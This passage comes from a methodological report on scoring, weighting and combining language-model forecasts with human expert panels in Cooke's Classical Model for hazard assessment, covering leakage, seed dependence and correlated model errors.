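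El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions where Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues. An ordinary search would mix the clues with many clean pages, so the effect would probably be smaller.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined four defences: a date filter, a second model that removes suspicious results, date limits on the data tools, and a block on sites that publish the answers. An audit still flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results. If a model reads 30 results per question and the flagged ones are scattered at random, it has more than a one-in-three chance of reading at least one, though that result may be irrelevant to the answer.

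Seed questions whose answers nobody knows yet avoid all of these problems. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models on economic indicators that have not been officially released, and the Great Lakes panel answered seeds of this kind. The analyst must check that the answers aren't already public and then wait for them.

### Private answers and simulated worlds

Unpublished measurements are also safe to use, because the analyst gives the model only the question. A monitoring agency could use gas readings that it hasn't released, and could reuse them with later models until it publishes the answers. Models trained after that date may have seen the answers, so the usual practice of publishing the whole elicitation makes the questions unsafe to reuse with those models.

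Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, generate private answers by simulation, using a city-building game, a strategy game about rival civilisations and a disease model. They stop a simulation, write a report on its current state and ask 24 language models what will happen next. Then they continue the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happens closely estimates its true probability, which nobody can observe for a real volcano.

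The models did poorly on these questions. Rare events in the city game had an average probability of 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In the strategy game, the models' 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the same models might do better at a higher setting. The reports also left out some of the simulation's state, but missing information can't fully explain the poor results, because only seven of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic equation that used only the report.

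### Testing for leaks

An analyst who has to use older seeds can test them for leakage. The Kodak prompt is an example of Gao and colleagues' method. It allows three answers, "up", "down" and "unknown", and the analyst adds up the probabilities that the model computes for the first two:

$$\text{lookahead propensity}=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}$$

A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer without any evidence in the prompt. Llama's average was well above zero for the years covered by its training data and almost zero for the year after. Its forecasts of share returns from news headlines were also more accurate where the value was high, but only before the training cutoff.

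To test whether a model remembers the answer to a seed question about a quantity, the analyst could ask for only the number and allow "unknown" as an answer. Many providers don't reveal the probabilities of a model's answers, but the analyst can ask repeatedly and count how often the model gives a number. A model that tends to guess will look as if it remembers, so the analyst should also ask the same kind of question about dates after the model's release and compare the counts. A low count doesn't prove that the model has no memory of the answer, since Li and colleagues found that memory can influence a forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

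### How the number of seeds changes the score

A model can answer thousands of seed questions if enough safe ones are available. But statistical accuracy falls as the number of seeds grows unless the expert is perfectly calibrated. The expert in the earlier example had 10%, 40%, 35% and 15% of the true values in the four bins, so its coverage was 75%. In the table, these shares stay the same and only the number of seeds changes.

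| Seeds | Values inside the 90% intervals | Statistic | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 3.96 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 75 | 19.8 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 198 | about 10<sup>−42</sup> |

The match between stated and observed shares is the same in every row, but the score falls because more seeds make luck a less plausible explanation for the mismatch. Even an excellent expert fails given enough seeds. One with 88% coverage and well-placed medians would score 0.94 on 100 seeds, 0.24 on 1,000 and 0.000000004 on 10,000.

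With this many seeds, small differences in coverage can produce absurdly unequal weights. On the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 79.1% coverage and Grok 4 had 76.4%, a difference that chance could explain. If their misses were split evenly above and below their intervals and their medians were well placed, Gemini's statistical accuracy would be about 100 billion times Grok's, and Gemini would get almost all the weight.

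Excalibur has a setting called calibration power that counteracts this. It multiplies the number of seeds in the formula by a fraction β:

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2\beta N\,I(s;p)\right)$$

With 1,000 seeds and β = 0.02, the formula treats the expert as having answered 20 questions, and the score in the last row returns to 0.27.

Even with this setting, it is unfair to score people on 20 seeds and models on 1,000. Suppose a person and a model are both perfectly calibrated. On 20 seeds, the person could get almost any score by luck, with a median of roughly 0.5. On 1,000 seeds, the model's observed shares would almost match the expected ones, and with β = 0.02 it would typically score above 0.99. The model would get about twice the person's weight just for answering more questions.

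Seed sets also differ in difficulty, which accounted for 62% of the variation in performance in Murphy's forecasting tests. People and models therefore need to answer the same seeds. In a mixed panel, the number of shared seeds depends on how many questions the people have time for. The analyst can still use the model's answers to other seeds to measure its coverage or fit a correction.

A panel made up only of models doesn't need the p-value. The relative information $I(s;p)$ is 0.099 in every row of the table, and the average logarithmic score that Zheng and Zhang use doesn't shrink as seeds are added either.

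### Seeds that share a cause

A thousand seed questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones if they are related, like the temperatures at several weather stations on the same hot day. Yuri Calleo calculates the size of this effect in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

Calleo's design effect δ measures how much related seeds inflate the test statistic on average, for an expert who is perfectly calibrated. Dividing the number of seeds by δ gives the effective number of seeds. If all pairs of seeds have the same correlation ρ and the experts give the usual three quantiles, then

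$$\delta=1+(N-1)\left(0.271\rho+0.214\rho^2+0.150\rho^3+\dots\right),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\delta}$$

Here ρ describes how strongly the true values tend to fall in the same part of the expert's distributions. With ρ = 0.25, 20 seeds are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and 1,000 seeds to only about 12. When the correlations differ between pairs, the effective number of seeds can't exceed 3.684 divided by the smallest correlation.

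The simplest correction divides the test statistic by δ, which is the same as setting the calibration power to 1/δ. Analysts previously had no statistical basis for choosing the power, and Cooke's guide discourages using it to steer results.

About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05. When Calleo simulated such experts on 100 strongly related seed questions, equivalent to about 13 independent ones, 68% scored below that level. The better versions of the correction reduced this to about 9%. Shared surprises lowered the scores of experts who knew less about the subject by more, even though their probabilities were correct.

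Three published studies show how large the effect may be on real panels:

| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

In the first study, eight of the 21 seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. The ranges are wide because answers to one set of seeds can't fully distinguish a biased expert from a year that surprised everyone. The correction raised the best expert's score in the oil study from 0.011 to 0.107, but the panel in the study of political violence still looked badly calibrated.

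Related seeds probably don't explain most of the low human scores. In 45 older studies, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, and 53% still would have if the design effect had been 2 in every study. The correction also didn't improve the pooled distributions in Calleo's simulations, because most of the experts who lost weight without the correction were badly calibrated. The correction matters more when an analyst uses a cut-off such as 0.05 or compares panels that answered different seeds.

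For an AI panel, drawing seeds from many sources is better than generating more from one. Calleo advises recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity, which lets analysts estimate the dependence between seeds later. When an analyst uses some seeds to fit a correction and others to compute scores, related seeds should stay in the same group. Otherwise, the correction will already reflect the unexpected outcomes in the scoring seeds.

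### Whether the seeds resemble the targets

The seed questions whose answers a model is least likely to have seen in training are often the least relevant to the risk being assessed. Questions about past eruptions would be good seeds for a future one, but volcanologists have already published the data, so the model may have seen the answers. It can't have seen next month's inflation rate, but predicting that doesn't test what it can infer about magma.

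Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on whether results carry over from one field to another. In the strategy game, true values exceeded the models' 75% quantiles in 56% of forecasts 150 turns ahead, rather than the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Lee and colleagues then asked 28 models about measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, and case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75% quantile 82% of the time. The models therefore set their upper quantiles too low in both the game and a real epidemic, even though the measles records are public and may have been in the training data.

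It is less clear that simulated questions identify the right models to trust. Model rankings on the simulated questions correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking and 0.86 with another forecasting leaderboard, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may reflect the models' general ability. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. If only general ability carries over from simulated to real questions, an analyst could choose the most capable models without using seed questions.

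A sensible compromise is to match the seeds to the targets in subject, time horizon and size of the numbers, and to get the answers from future or unpublished measurements. For Kolumbo, the answers could be next month's count of small earthquakes or gas readings from an unreleased survey. These questions still test only how well a system judges the volcano's everyday behaviour, not a major eruption.

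### When to score a model again

A model's score may not hold when the analyst uses the model differently. Murphy tested three models with and without an instruction to keep a running summary of the evidence and a current probability. The table shows their results on the ForecastBench index, where higher is better.

| Model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
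| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 |

The summary reversed the ranking. The initial differences were small, and GPT-5.4's decline could be due to chance, but the two Gemini models improved too much for chance to explain. Weights based on the first column would have favoured the model that came last in the second.

A new model version's training data may include the answers to old seed questions. If a panel of volcanologists answers 20 seed questions and the answers then become public, a model released a year later can't be compared fairly with the panel on those questions. The analyst would have to bring the panel back for new questions or use ones whose answers have stayed private.

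The analyst should tie each score to one model version with a fixed prompt, reasoning setting, set of tools, number of runs and correction, and rescore when any of these changes. A new version should be scored on seed questions whose answers became public only after its release or were never published. If the old version is still available, both should answer the new seeds, because scores from different sets of seeds aren't comparable. Repeating a few old questions before each use is worthwhile even when the analyst has changed nothing. If the answers differ by more than the usual scatter between runs, the provider may have changed the system, and the analyst should rescore it before using its estimates.

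## Tests of weighting AI systems by their scores

A good score on seed questions justifies a larger weight only if the weighted panel does better on other questions. Researchers have tested this for language models with exam questions and event forecasts. The closest test on a hazard is older and used computer models of the COVID-19 epidemic, not language models.

### Epidemic models as experts

In 2021, research groups were submitting weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in each American state to a public archive. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022), which Cooke co-authored, treated 22 of the models behind these forecasts as experts and scored them with the Classical Model, as Cooke's guidance on computer code allows. The models forecast how many people would die of COVID-19 in a given state in the week ending four weeks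 later. They gave five quantiles, the usual three plus 25% and 75%, which divided the possible values into six bins. Each model had 1,572 usable forecasts, or about 32 for each of 49 states.

The models were overconfident, much as people are. Only six of the 22 (27%) had a median statistical accuracy above 0.05 across the states. The share was the same in the database of human experts, although a test with 32 seeds is stricter than one with ten. The two models with the best point forecasts ranked in the bottom third when the scoring included their stated uncertainty. A baseline that repeated the latest weekly death toll, with a range based on past changes, had the third-best product of statistical accuracy and information. Related seeds may explain some of the low scores, because a new wave could make a model's forecasts miss for several weeks in a row.

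The team then compared three ways of combining the forecasts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already combined them by taking the median of the models' values for each quantile.

| Combination | Median product of accuracy and information | States with statistical accuracy below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC median | 0.32 | 12 of 49 |
| Performance weights | 0.21 | 0 of 49 |
| Equal weights | 0.01 | almost three-quarters |

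Performance weights clearly beat equal weights, but this was an in-sample test. The CDC's median had a higher typical score than performance weights, even though it needed no seed questions and had no benefit of hindsight, but performance weights were more consistent across states.

The equal-weight pool probably did badly because averaging 22 conflicting distributions produces very wide intervals, which lower statistical accuracy. For example, with 32 seeds, if the two outer bins were empty and the other four held 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the true values, statistical accuracy would be about 0.01. In November 2021 the CDC switched to performance weights too, but based them on a version of the interval score.

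### Language models on exam questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, published in July 2026, is the most direct test with language models. Zheng and Zhang asked each model for a probability for every answer option on questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, they randomly chose 20% of the questions as seeds and used the rest as targets, then averaged the results over five such splits. A model's weight in a subject depends on its average logarithmic score on that subject's seeds.

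One panel had three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The other had the same three plus four models of varying ability: two versions of Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small GPT-OSS-20b. The table shows the percentage of target questions for which the most probable answer was correct.

| Method | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
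|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 93.5 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Majority vote | 94.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 93.9 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 83.8 |
| One weight per model | 94.2 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 87.0 |
| Separate weights by subject | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 87.8 |

Among the three leading models, weighting made almost no difference on MMLU but gained two points over equal weights on MMLU-Pro. The models were less alike on MMLU-Pro than the panel's description suggests, with GPT-5.4 getting 73.6% of the questions right, against 85.2% for Gemini and 87.8% for Claude. In the mixed panel, weighting gained two points on MMLU and four on MMLU-Pro.

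Most of the gain in the mixed panel came from limiting the harm done by the weaker models. Adding four models to the panel of three raised the weighted accuracy by 0.2 points on MMLU and lowered it by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, an analyst who used the seeds only to pick the best model and then relied on it alone would have done as well as with all seven.

Averaging also made confident errors less common, with either equal or subject weights. Claude alone gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on about 3.3% of the questions, while the mixed panel did so on 1.7% to 1.8%. Subject weights didn't improve calibration, at least for the three-model panel on MMLU-Pro. The average gap between the panel's confidence and its accuracy was 11.4 percentage points with subject weights and 11.1 with equal weights. Averaging probably made the panel underconfident, because it pulls the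 probabilities of different answers closer together.

As expected with this formula, the weights are fairly even. The models' average scores on MMLU-Pro give weights of about 41% for Claude, 35% for Gemini and 24% for GPT-5.4.

Zheng and Zhang also added artificial experts that answered at random, always chose the same option or put a high probability on a wrong answer. Equal weights and majority voting became less accurate as the share of these experts grew, and weights from seed questions limited the loss. Subject weights helped most when an expert was bad at only one subject. With three real models and five artificial experts that were reliable except in economics, accuracy on the economics questions was 67% with equal weights, 85% with one weight per expert and 89% with subject weights. One weight per expert did worse than equal weights when the artificial experts were specialists who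 knew only their own subject. Its accuracy in business was 88%, compared with 98% for equal weights, because the specialists' poor results in other subjects lowered their weight in the subject they knew.

But separate weights for each subject need enough seeds. With five seeds per subject, subject weights gave 85.9% accuracy on the mixed panel's MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 86.5% for one weight per model. With fifty, subject weights gave 87.4%, compared with 86.8%. An analyst with only ten or twenty seeds on several topics should therefore probably calculate one score per expert.

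These results don't test the Classical Model, since the weights follow a different formula. The random split also guarantees that the seeds resemble the targets. Zheng and Zhang say the weights may depend on this resemblance, which a hazard panel can rarely achieve.

### Weights for event forecasts

Event forecasts are closer to risk assessment, because the outcomes are in the future. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used past forecasts by 70 models on ForecastBench. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, so that the models in each group had answered the same questions. Within each group, they paired the models weaker than the best one, which made 1,121 pairs in total. For each pair, they fitted weights on half the answers and tested them on the other half.

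| Result on the test half | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pair at least as accurate as both its members | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Pair at least as accurate as the group's best model | 28.1% | 6.2% |

The fitted weights do more than divide influence between two models. If the models give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined forecast is

$$\min\{1,\;w_1p_1+w_2p_2\}$$

and the weights needn't add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would turn two forecasts of 40% into 32%. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting forecasts that are generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues ran a control experiment and concluded that recalibrating individual models can't generally explain how weaker pairs matched the best model. But they split the answers at random and not by date, so parts of the same question could end up in both halves. The weights might do less well on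 next year's questions.

Larger panels did little better than pairs. At least one fitted pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one set of three did so in 12, and at least one set of five did so in 11.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted combinations of 15 models on 160 prediction-market questions that had resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later. The fitted combinations had better Brier scores than any single model and than simple rules such as the mean and the median, even though leakage had distorted scores on the older questions. On the original question set, the large commercial models led the small ones by 35.8%, but on questions that were new to all the models the lead was only 8.9%. Weights that simply reflected past scores would therefore have favoured the large models too much.

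Both tests fitted the weights on far more questions than a hazard panel has seeds. A model's score also doesn't measure whether the model adds anything the others lack. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4 ranked third of five models on its own but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Cooke's weights would not reflect this, because they depend on each expert's own record.

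### The missing test on a hazard panel

No published study appears to have given language models the seed questions from a past hazard panel, calculated Cooke's scores and added the models to the weighted pool. The AI panel that repeated a human study of sea-level rise used equal weights. The questions and the experts' answers for such a test are public, but the true values are public too, and the models may have seen them in training.

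A new panel could avoid this problem with little extra work. While the volcanologists answer 20 seed questions about future or unpublished measurements, the analyst can put the same questions to several models. Cross-validation on the seeds would show whether the pool does better with the models than without them. One panel would provide only weak evidence, because weights from so few seeds are unstable. Combined results from several panels would be the first direct evidence on whether performance weights work for language models in risk elicitation.

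### Panels of people and models

Where models outscore people, the people may still improve the combined estimate. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this with 171 neuroscientists and three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The task was to look at two versions of a study's abstract and pick the one with the real results. The neuroscientists rated their own confidence. For the models, confidence was the difference between the two versions in how predictable the model found the text. A formula then combined the two judgments:

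$$P(\text{first version is real})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_Hx_H+w_Mx_M)}}$$

Here $x_H$ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second, and $x_M$ is the model's confidence, signed the same way. The constant $b$ and the weights $w_H$ and $w_M$ come from other questions with known answers. A confident neuroscientist can therefore outweigh a hesitant model, even if the model is right more often.

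The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues say that for this to happen, confidence must correlate with accuracy, and people and models must find different questions hard. They expected the benefit to shrink as models' lead in accuracy over people grew, and Llama 2 is now very old.

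For quantities, the second condition has a simple form. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_M$, the person's have a larger one, $\sigma_H$, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the person is

$$w_H=\frac{\sigma_M^2-\rho\,\sigma_M\sigma_H}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2-2\rho\,\sigma_M\sigma_H}$$

This is above zero only if ρ is smaller than $\sigma_M/\sigma_H$. For example, the model and the person might estimate how many days an eruption will last, with standard deviations of 20 and 30 days respectively.

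| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 18.1 days | 19.6 days |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20 days | 23.8 days |

If the correlation is low, including the person improves the estimate even when the analyst takes a plain average, but if it is high, any weight on the person makes the estimate worse. An analyst could estimate the correlation from the seed questions, but only roughly with ten or twenty of them.

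Other comparisons have had mixed results. Alur and colleagues fitted weights to their AI system's forecasts and to market prices, which combine many people's judgments. On the busy markets where the combination beat the price, the AI system received about a third of the weight. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI system received most of the weight, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse.

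*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well people and models ranked 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The correlation with the actual ranking was 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.45 for the best of three experts who had finished or nearly finished business degrees. Combining the best human ranking with the best model's did not improve accuracy, and mixing in weaker evaluators lowered it. With only 30 projects, a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The people and models also worked from the same project summaries, whereas a volcanologist who has worked on a volcano may know things about it that no document contains, so the result may not apply to a hazard panel.

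A panel of human experts and AI models also needs a rule for how many places each model gets. In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (2023), Mueller, Thoring and colleagues had GPT-4 play 20 experts who had taken part in a Delphi study on the future of offices. The human and simulated experts rated how likely 23 scenarios were, on a scale from −2 to 2. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.64. But the simulated experts agreed with each other much more, with a typical standard deviation of 0.47 against 1.13 for the humans, and their average ratings were about twice as far from neutral. With one vote each, they would have had half the votes in a joint panel and pushed the results towards the extremes, although all their answers came from one model. It would be more sensible to average a model's answers and give the average one place.

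Mueller and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to imitate individual panelists, giving it their names and careers. Its ratings correlated at only 0.11 with the panelists' own. Newer models might do better, but an analyst shouldn't assume that a model can replace a specialist who declined to take part.

### Alternatives to a weighted place

The Classical Model often gives all the weight to one or two experts, so a language model that did well on ten seed questions could displace an entire human panel. An analyst who wants to prevent this can cap the language model's weight, or publish the pooled distribution with and without the language model.

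The model can also answer the questions with no weight, as a comparison for the human experts. In summer 2025, an elicitation specialist tried this with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the SHELF format, the models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and the percentage by which British mortality would fall if fine-particle pollution dropped to the World Health Organization's guideline level. The specialist instructed them to use only a dossier of evidence, and each model answered five times.

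All ten models gave coherent first estimates with reasons. Their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, a spread that might also occur among human experts. They did worst at the SHELF step in which experts check their answers, where about half the models sometimes changed their numbers in a way that contradicted their own reasoning. One model regularly wrote more than 20,000 words, far too many to read during a live session. Nobody knows the true answer to either question, so the trial tested whether the answers made sense, not whether they were accurate.

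The specialist's main worry was whether human experts would accept an AI participant or feel it was there to replace them. Confidentiality is another problem, since questions about a sensitive site would go to an outside company unless the analyst ran the model on their own computers. Providers may also update their models in the middle of a project.

Experts who see the AI model's answer may also anchor on it, keeping their own estimates close to it. To guard against this, the analyst can show the answer only after the experts have written down theirs. In the Classical Model, the analyst should also leave the AI model's quantiles out when setting the range for the information scores, so that they don't affect the human experts' weights.

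Hiding the official AI estimate from experts doesn't help if they have already asked a chatbot themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult in private. If ten experts all start from the same chatbot's figure, their errors will cancel out less well, and the analyst may mistake their agreement for independent support. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* guarded against chatbot use by having its three experts work from printed pages on camera. The online participants' material contained invisible instructions that would make a chatbot use telltale words.

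AI advice can also help people. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when it was prompted to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why. Even with better individual forecasts, a panel's average could suffer if everyone's errors became more alike. A Delphi study offers a reasonable compromise, because the analyst can add the model's estimate and reasons to the summary experts see after the first round. Mueller and colleagues also recommend independent ratings, and say the panel should know which contributions came from AI.

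In an all-AI panel, models can also exchange forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that accuracy improved when three different models reviewed each other's forecasts, but not when the three were identical. Exchanging forecasts doesn't require seed questions, although the analyst would still need some to check the result.

### Who answers for an estimate

Another objection to giving a model weight is that a public body shouldn't rely on a judgment that nobody is accountable for, however well the model scored. A volcanologist whose estimate goes into an evacuation plan can defend it at an inquiry and has a reputation to lose, whereas a language model can generate a defence of almost any number and faces no consequences if the number was careless.

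The usual reply is that whoever decides to use the estimate is responsible for it. This is largely true of human panels too, since the analyst chooses the seeds, the cut-off and the weighting method, and the pooled distribution may not match any single expert's opinion. In epidemic modelling, Colonna and colleagues point out that uncertainty scores measure how well the modelling groups judged the limits of their own models. An analyst using a language model is in a similar position to those groups, having chosen the model version, the prompt and any correction.

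The reply identifies who is responsible, but that person may be less able to explain the estimate. An epidemiologist can trace a bad forecast to an assumption about infection rates and change it, but an analyst can't trace a model's 2% estimate for an eruption in the same way. Li and colleagues found that a model's written reasons may leave out what influenced its estimate.

One remedy is to have a named specialist review the AI system's estimate and accept or reject it before it goes into the risk model. The specialist should write down their own estimate first, because seeing the AI system's figure could anchor their judgment.

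## Errors that AI systems share

Performance weights do not account for whether two experts are repeating the same source. Suppose a panel has four volcanologists and one AI system, all with the same score, so each holds 20% of the weight. If the analyst instead enters the AI system as five personas, each with that same score, the panel has nine members and the AI system holds 56% of the weight. If the volcanologists put the chance of an eruption at 1% and the AI system puts it at 5%, the pooled estimate rises from 1.8% to 3.2% without any new information.

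In general, if a member holds a share *w* of the weight, *m* copies of that member hold

$$\frac{mw}{mw+1-w}$$

If an AI system's product of accuracy and information were twice that of each of four volcanologists, the system would hold a third of the total weight when counted as one panel member and 71% when counted as five. Duplication is therefore a bigger problem when the system scores well.

Personas are rarely exact copies of each other, and models from different companies are even less likely to be, so the important question is how much of their error they share.

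### The effective number of experts

Suppose *M* experts estimate a quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions, each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left[1+(M-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent experts the bracket would be 1. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

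$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.65, 15 models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 5 experts | 15 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

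The formula assumes equally accurate experts, the same correlation for every pair and a plain average. If one model is much more accurate than the rest, it may beat the average. Correlation also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all 15 models' estimates were ten times too high on every question, the formula could still give a large effective number.

The effective number measures duplication, not quality, so an effective 1.5 very good models may still be more useful than four mediocre specialists. It also describes the precision of an average estimate, not the width of Cooke's pooled distribution. The Classical Model averages probabilities, so adding copies of a model shifts the weight but doesn't automatically narrow the pooled distribution.

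*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that when a panel makes yes-or-no decisions by majority vote, the average correlation between errors may not show where another vote would help. One more vote changes the result only if the others are almost evenly split, so a new member could be useful on those questions even if its errors usually match the panel's.

### How often models make the same mistakes

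The broadest measurements come from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

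The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. The result still shows that models often fail together, but an agreement rate can't be used in the formula for the effective number.

Numerical estimates allow the correlation between models' errors to be calculated directly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 estimation puzzles, similar to the one about covering Pennsylvania in pennies. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged them over each model's answers to the same question. These average errors correlated at 0.83 between models. A few questions with enormous or minuscule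 answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67.

Asking the same model again helped even less. The errors in two answers from one model correlated at 0.91, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The models also shared a bias, as every model overestimated on average. Averaging across models did not reduce this bias.

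The models in this test were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for leading systems. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) includes newer models. It compares their estimates of how strongly different variables affect an outcome, which is close to what a statistician might ask an expert. Over 34 such estimates, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models, whose errors correlated at 0.99 with each other.

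Some tasks produce less overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Errors correlated at 0.39 between models, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates should have been right about 94% of the time.

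Agreement among the judges was also a poor guide to certainty. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had been independent.

### Why one forecasting figure is too high

Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between AI systems' errors in forecasting events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and the error correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among people.

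The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If one forecaster always says 30% and another always says 60%, their errors are −0.7 and −0.4 when the event happens, and 0.3 and 0.6 when it doesn't. The correlation between their errors is exactly 1, although neither forecaster uses any information about the questions.

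Random numbers have the same effect. Suppose two forecasters write down unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions end in yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation of their errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}=0.86$$

This is higher than Spiro's figure for real models. Those models did far better than random guessing, so we can't tell from the example how much of the 0.77 comes from the outcome, but it does show that a correlation this high can arise without any shared mistake. The human range may therefore not be comparable unless it also comes from yes-or-no questions with errors defined the same way.

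An analyst could remove the outcome's effect by calculating the correlation separately for questions that ended in yes and questions that ended in no, because the outcome is constant within each group. Applying the same calculation to individual people's forecasts on the same questions would give a fair comparison.

The puzzle study could have had the same flaw, because the errors of a model that always guessed a million would depend only on the true answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this by removing the part of each error that rises or falls steadily with the size of the true answer. The correlation between models was still 0.60 to 0.69, so their result is the better basis for estimating an effective number. By the formula, Spiro's three models would be equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, but that figure is calculated from the inflated correlation.

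### Where the shared errors come from

Models could make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, because their developers trained them in similar ways, because some questions are hard for everyone, or because the answer key is wrong. The evidence can put a rough limit on how many shared mistakes come from hard questions or a wrong answer key, but it can't separate the effects of shared text from those of similar training.

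A wrong answer key makes every model that knows the right answer look wrong in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for puzzles on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They found 29, or 5.5% of the total. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the average shared error by only about 5%, so large mistakes in the key explain little of it, though this check would miss smaller mistakes.

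Two models can fail the same multiple-choice question just because it is hard. When they estimate a quantity, difficulty can make both estimates very inaccurate, but one may be too high and the other too low. A high correlation between their signed errors means that they also tend to miss in the same direction, which difficulty doesn't explain.

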